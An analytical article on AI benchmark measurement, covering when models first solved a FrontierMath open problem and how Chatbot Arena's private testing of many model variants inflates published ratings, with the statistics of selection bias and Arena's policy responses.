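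Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Barreto and Price, who had worked on the Erdős problems, with getting the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. A reader commented that their prompts might have contributed more to the breakthrough than the model did. Epoch's later tests make that less likely. After finishing its own harness for the collection, Epoch gave the problem to six other models or model settings, with four attempts each.

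| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

These results come from Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. Epoch did not check whether the three successful models could also write a full proof of the general result, so their success may be narrower than GPT-5.4 Pro's.

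Opus 4.6 could solve the problem before anyone published a solution. The model was public by 20 February, when METR added it to its chart of public models, but the first solution appeared only in March, from GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer model by another company. A timeline of first solutions would therefore show the ability starting with GPT-5.4 Pro, even though an older model already had it.

A model with a 25% chance of success per attempt, the rate Opus 4.6 achieved, would fail four times in a row about 32% of the time. The three models that scored zero might therefore have been able to solve the problem occasionally, so the ability may be older still. To rule out a 25% chance with 95% confidence, Epoch would have needed 11 failures in a row from a model, and to rule out a 5% chance it would have needed 59. Epoch also wanted to test Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had withdrawn the model, so nobody will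 find out whether it could have solved the problem unless someone can run it again.

The more often people try a model on a problem, the sooner they are likely to find out that it can solve it. If they make *a* attempts per month and each succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1 / (*a* × *p*) months on average. If *p* is 25%, that is eight months with one attempt every two months, and about six days with 20 attempts a month. A burst of first solutions after a product launch may therefore partly reflect how many people tried the new model on old problems.

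Epoch AI created its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems partly to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics, but the collection has since changed. According to its changelog, Epoch removed the hypergraph problem on 31 July because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. That problem was the benchmark's first AI success, and it no longer counts toward the current total. Epoch also stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell a problem that models have failed to solve from one they have barely tried.

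Until September, Epoch counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously, and as solved by humans otherwise. It then introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where people directed the work but probably would not have succeeded without AI. Epoch applied the label to several older solutions and suggested counting them as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. Following this advice would have raised the number of AI solutions even if no new problems had been solved.

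To estimate more accurately when models gained an ability, a tester would give every new model the whole list at release, with the same harness and number of attempts, and keep old models available to test on problems that someone solves later. AI companies would have to cooperate, since they decide when to withdraw a model. The tester would also need to keep removed problems in a separate series, so that changes to the list did not look like changes in ability.

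The date of the first solution is still useful because AI systems must have had the ability by then. One success by any model may be enough for someone deciding whether to try AI on a problem or prepare for what it can do. But it is a mistake to treat the months between two first solutions as the time AI systems needed to improve from one to the other.

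## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private variants

Besides repeating runs of one model, a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, lets developers do this testing in private. Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will on average be too high.

### How votes become a rating

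Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of several American universities and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models that the site picks. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which finds the ratings R that best fit all the votes under the rule

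P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction.

Arena lists only models that the public can use, but it also tests unreleased models under codenames. It shares each result privately with the developer and then removes the model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a codenamed model gets a public score only if it meets both the developer's criteria for release and Arena's requirements. A variant that does badly may therefore never get a public score.

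### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes and the leaderboard history of 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Arena's published data left out the private tests, so the team also collected 5,864 battles (comparisons between two models) from the site between January and March 2025, asking the models in each battle to identify themselves.

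"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 codenamed models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 43 in total, counting those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

These numbers are estimates because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the team had to reassign them. The team had 73 answers identifying one codenamed model as Meta's, but only a single such answer for two of the 27. Another 14 codenamed models never gave an answer that identified their developer, so the true totals could be higher. The team did not see the private ratings, so they could not tell how much Meta's variants differed or how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

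Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulating a developer whose variants differ in quality around an average rating of 1,200. The best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above that average. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and the appendix support the lower figure.

They also tried the method on the real site in March 2025, submitting two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. A developer who published only the higher rating would still have gained four places.

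The team then submitted two different release candidates of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version to the other.

### How far the best of 27 equal variants overshoots

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each measured rating is the true rating plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. A single rating is as likely to be too low as too high. If F(x) is the probability that one rating is below x, then the probability that the highest of N ratings is below x is F(x)^N, because all N must be below x.

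A single rating exceeds the truth by more than two standard errors only 2.3% of the time. With 27 variants, the chance that none of them does so is 0.977^27, or about 54%, so the best one has a 46% chance of being at least that far too high. For the average overshoot, Singh and colleagues derive

expected overshoot = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

If N is at least 2, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) wherever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the overshoot is positive whenever the ratings contain any error. For normal errors and N = 27, the integral is 2.0 standard errors. The paper uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 2.57, nearly 30% too high.

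For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the team calculates a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Multiplying the two factors gives the expected overshoot in points.

| Equal variants tested | Overshoot in standard errors | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
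| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 | 16 | 9 |

The first few variants add the most to the overshoot. Going from one variant to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, while going from ten to 100 adds less than one. Collecting four times as many votes for each variant halves the overshoot.

An overshoot of 13 points reflects only a small difference in quality, since a model that is truly 13 points better wins about 52% of its battles. But it can change the order of close competitors. If one developer's models are 10 points worse than a rival's, but it publishes the best of 27 equally good variants while the rival submits one, its model will on average appear about 3 points ahead.

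### The part of the gain that is real

Variants usually differ because developers train them on different data or with different settings, so the best-rated variant is partly better than the others and partly lucky. If the variants' true ratings are normally distributed with standard deviation t, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and the highest of 27 measured ratings is on average 2.0 of these standard deviations above the mean. A share t² / (t² + s²) of this lead is real, and the rest is error. With 3,000 votes per variant, the lead divides as follows.

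| Standard deviation of true quality, in points | Expected lead of the best-rated variant | Real | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the larger the total gain from publishing the best one and the smaller the error. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and point out that part of it remains no matter how many votes are collected. But that remaining part is a real difference between the variants, and users of the published variant benefit from it if they want the same things as Arena's voters.

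Gains on Arena may not carry over to other tests. Researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of data from Arena battles. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Meta model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users with an AI judge. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, its score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Choosing a variant by its Arena rating could likewise favour whatever appeals to Arena's voters without improving the model elsewhere.

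The Llama 4 release showed how much a ranked model can differ from the released one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version of Meta's Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the official version came out, users noticed that it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes for that version would have measured its appeal more precisely, but not the appeal of the model that people could download.

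### The operators' reply

Arena answered the first version of the paper in 2025 and disputed several of its claims.

Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objected that the paper's claim of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. For 50 equal variants and 3,000 votes, the calculation above gives 14 points and the paper's formula gives 18, so both sides agree that noise alone adds fewer than 20 points. The paper's figure of 50 points is larger because it also includes real differences between variants, and it does depend on the spread the team assumed.

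Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped and that the paper had left the intervals out. The paper's later version includes them. Arena is right that the result doesn't show unreliable measurement, but selecting the best score produces a bias even with ordinary noise.

On preferential treatment, Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues counted six Cohere models, all from the period of their study, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Developers may therefore have used the same permission very unequally, either because large companies build more models or because others did not know about the option.

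Arena responded to criticism about secrecy by pointing out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised in the same reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier version had not made this clear.

Arena also rejected the paper's claim that training on Arena data improved performance by 112%, because the gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and no human votes. The 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on that test and does not apply to Arena ratings. Finally, Arena objected that the paper gave open models a share of only 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The later version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, which together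 come close to Arena's figure.

Arena defended private testing itself. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if such testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

### Fresh votes after release

Arena mainly argued that the selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the error, though how quickly depends on what happens to the old votes, but they don't remove real differences between the variants.

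Before the dispute, Arena published a rating once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The published rating could therefore be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose the variant. With 27 equally strong variants, the chosen one's rating would overshoot its true value by about 16 points on average. If Arena keeps those votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the expected overshoot falls to about 8 points. Getting it below 2 points takes about 14,000 new votes. If Arena counted only new votes, the expected overshoot would be zero immediately, although the rating would be less precise at first.

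In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release. It did not promise to discard the earlier votes.

The rules on the site in late October 2026, titled *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply the "preliminary" label more widely. Any model that Arena first tested anonymously now has a preliminary score until it has "enough fresh votes" after release. Arena has dropped the threshold of ten variants, but it also no longer specifies how many votes are enough. In the rules, Arena still doesn't say that it discards the votes from before release.

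The same rules allow multiple private variants, subject to the system's constraints. A private test lasts until the rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it does not stop, and it publishes the score. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem for these early listings. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) already contained all of these provisions.

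Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. The October rules contain neither measure, and they don't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried. Arena did adopt another of the paper's recommendations, a public list of the models it has retired.

### A rising top rating without better models

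Suppose the true ratings of a developer's variants always average 1,400, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. If the developer tests one variant in the first year, ten in the second, 27 in the third and 100 in the fourth, and publishes only the highest-rated one each year, the published ratings will on average be 1,400, 1,432, 1,442 and 1,453. They rise by 53 points even though the developer has not become any better at building models. Collecting new votes on the published variants would remove only about 5 of those points, because the rest comes from picking a better variant out of a larger group.

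If the variants were all identical, the published rating would still rise by 16 points over the four years, but new votes would eventually remove the whole rise.

The leaderboard's top rating is also the highest of the developers' best ratings, so it tends to rise as more developers take part. Competition for first place can be close. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model retook first place a day later. Singh and colleagues think such a quick return is unlikely unless a company tests several variants at once. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the dates alone how many variants Google tried.

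Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards as the Arena Leaderboard Dataset. Anyone can use it to plot the top rating over time, but correcting the plot for selection would require knowing how many private variants were tested for each entry and how they scored.

Changes in the voting can also shift the ratings. The share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, which helps models that are good at those languages. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models in the study had almost stopped appearing in battles. Their ratings came mostly from earlier prompts, so comparing an old model with a new one depends on a chain of battles under different conditions.

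A large rise in scores is still meaningful. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant, a developer would need hundreds of thousands of variants for the best to score 100 points above the average. Selection can explain a lead of 10 or 20 points, but a rise of several hundred points over a few years would need another cause, such as better models or a change in how Arena collects and weighs votes.
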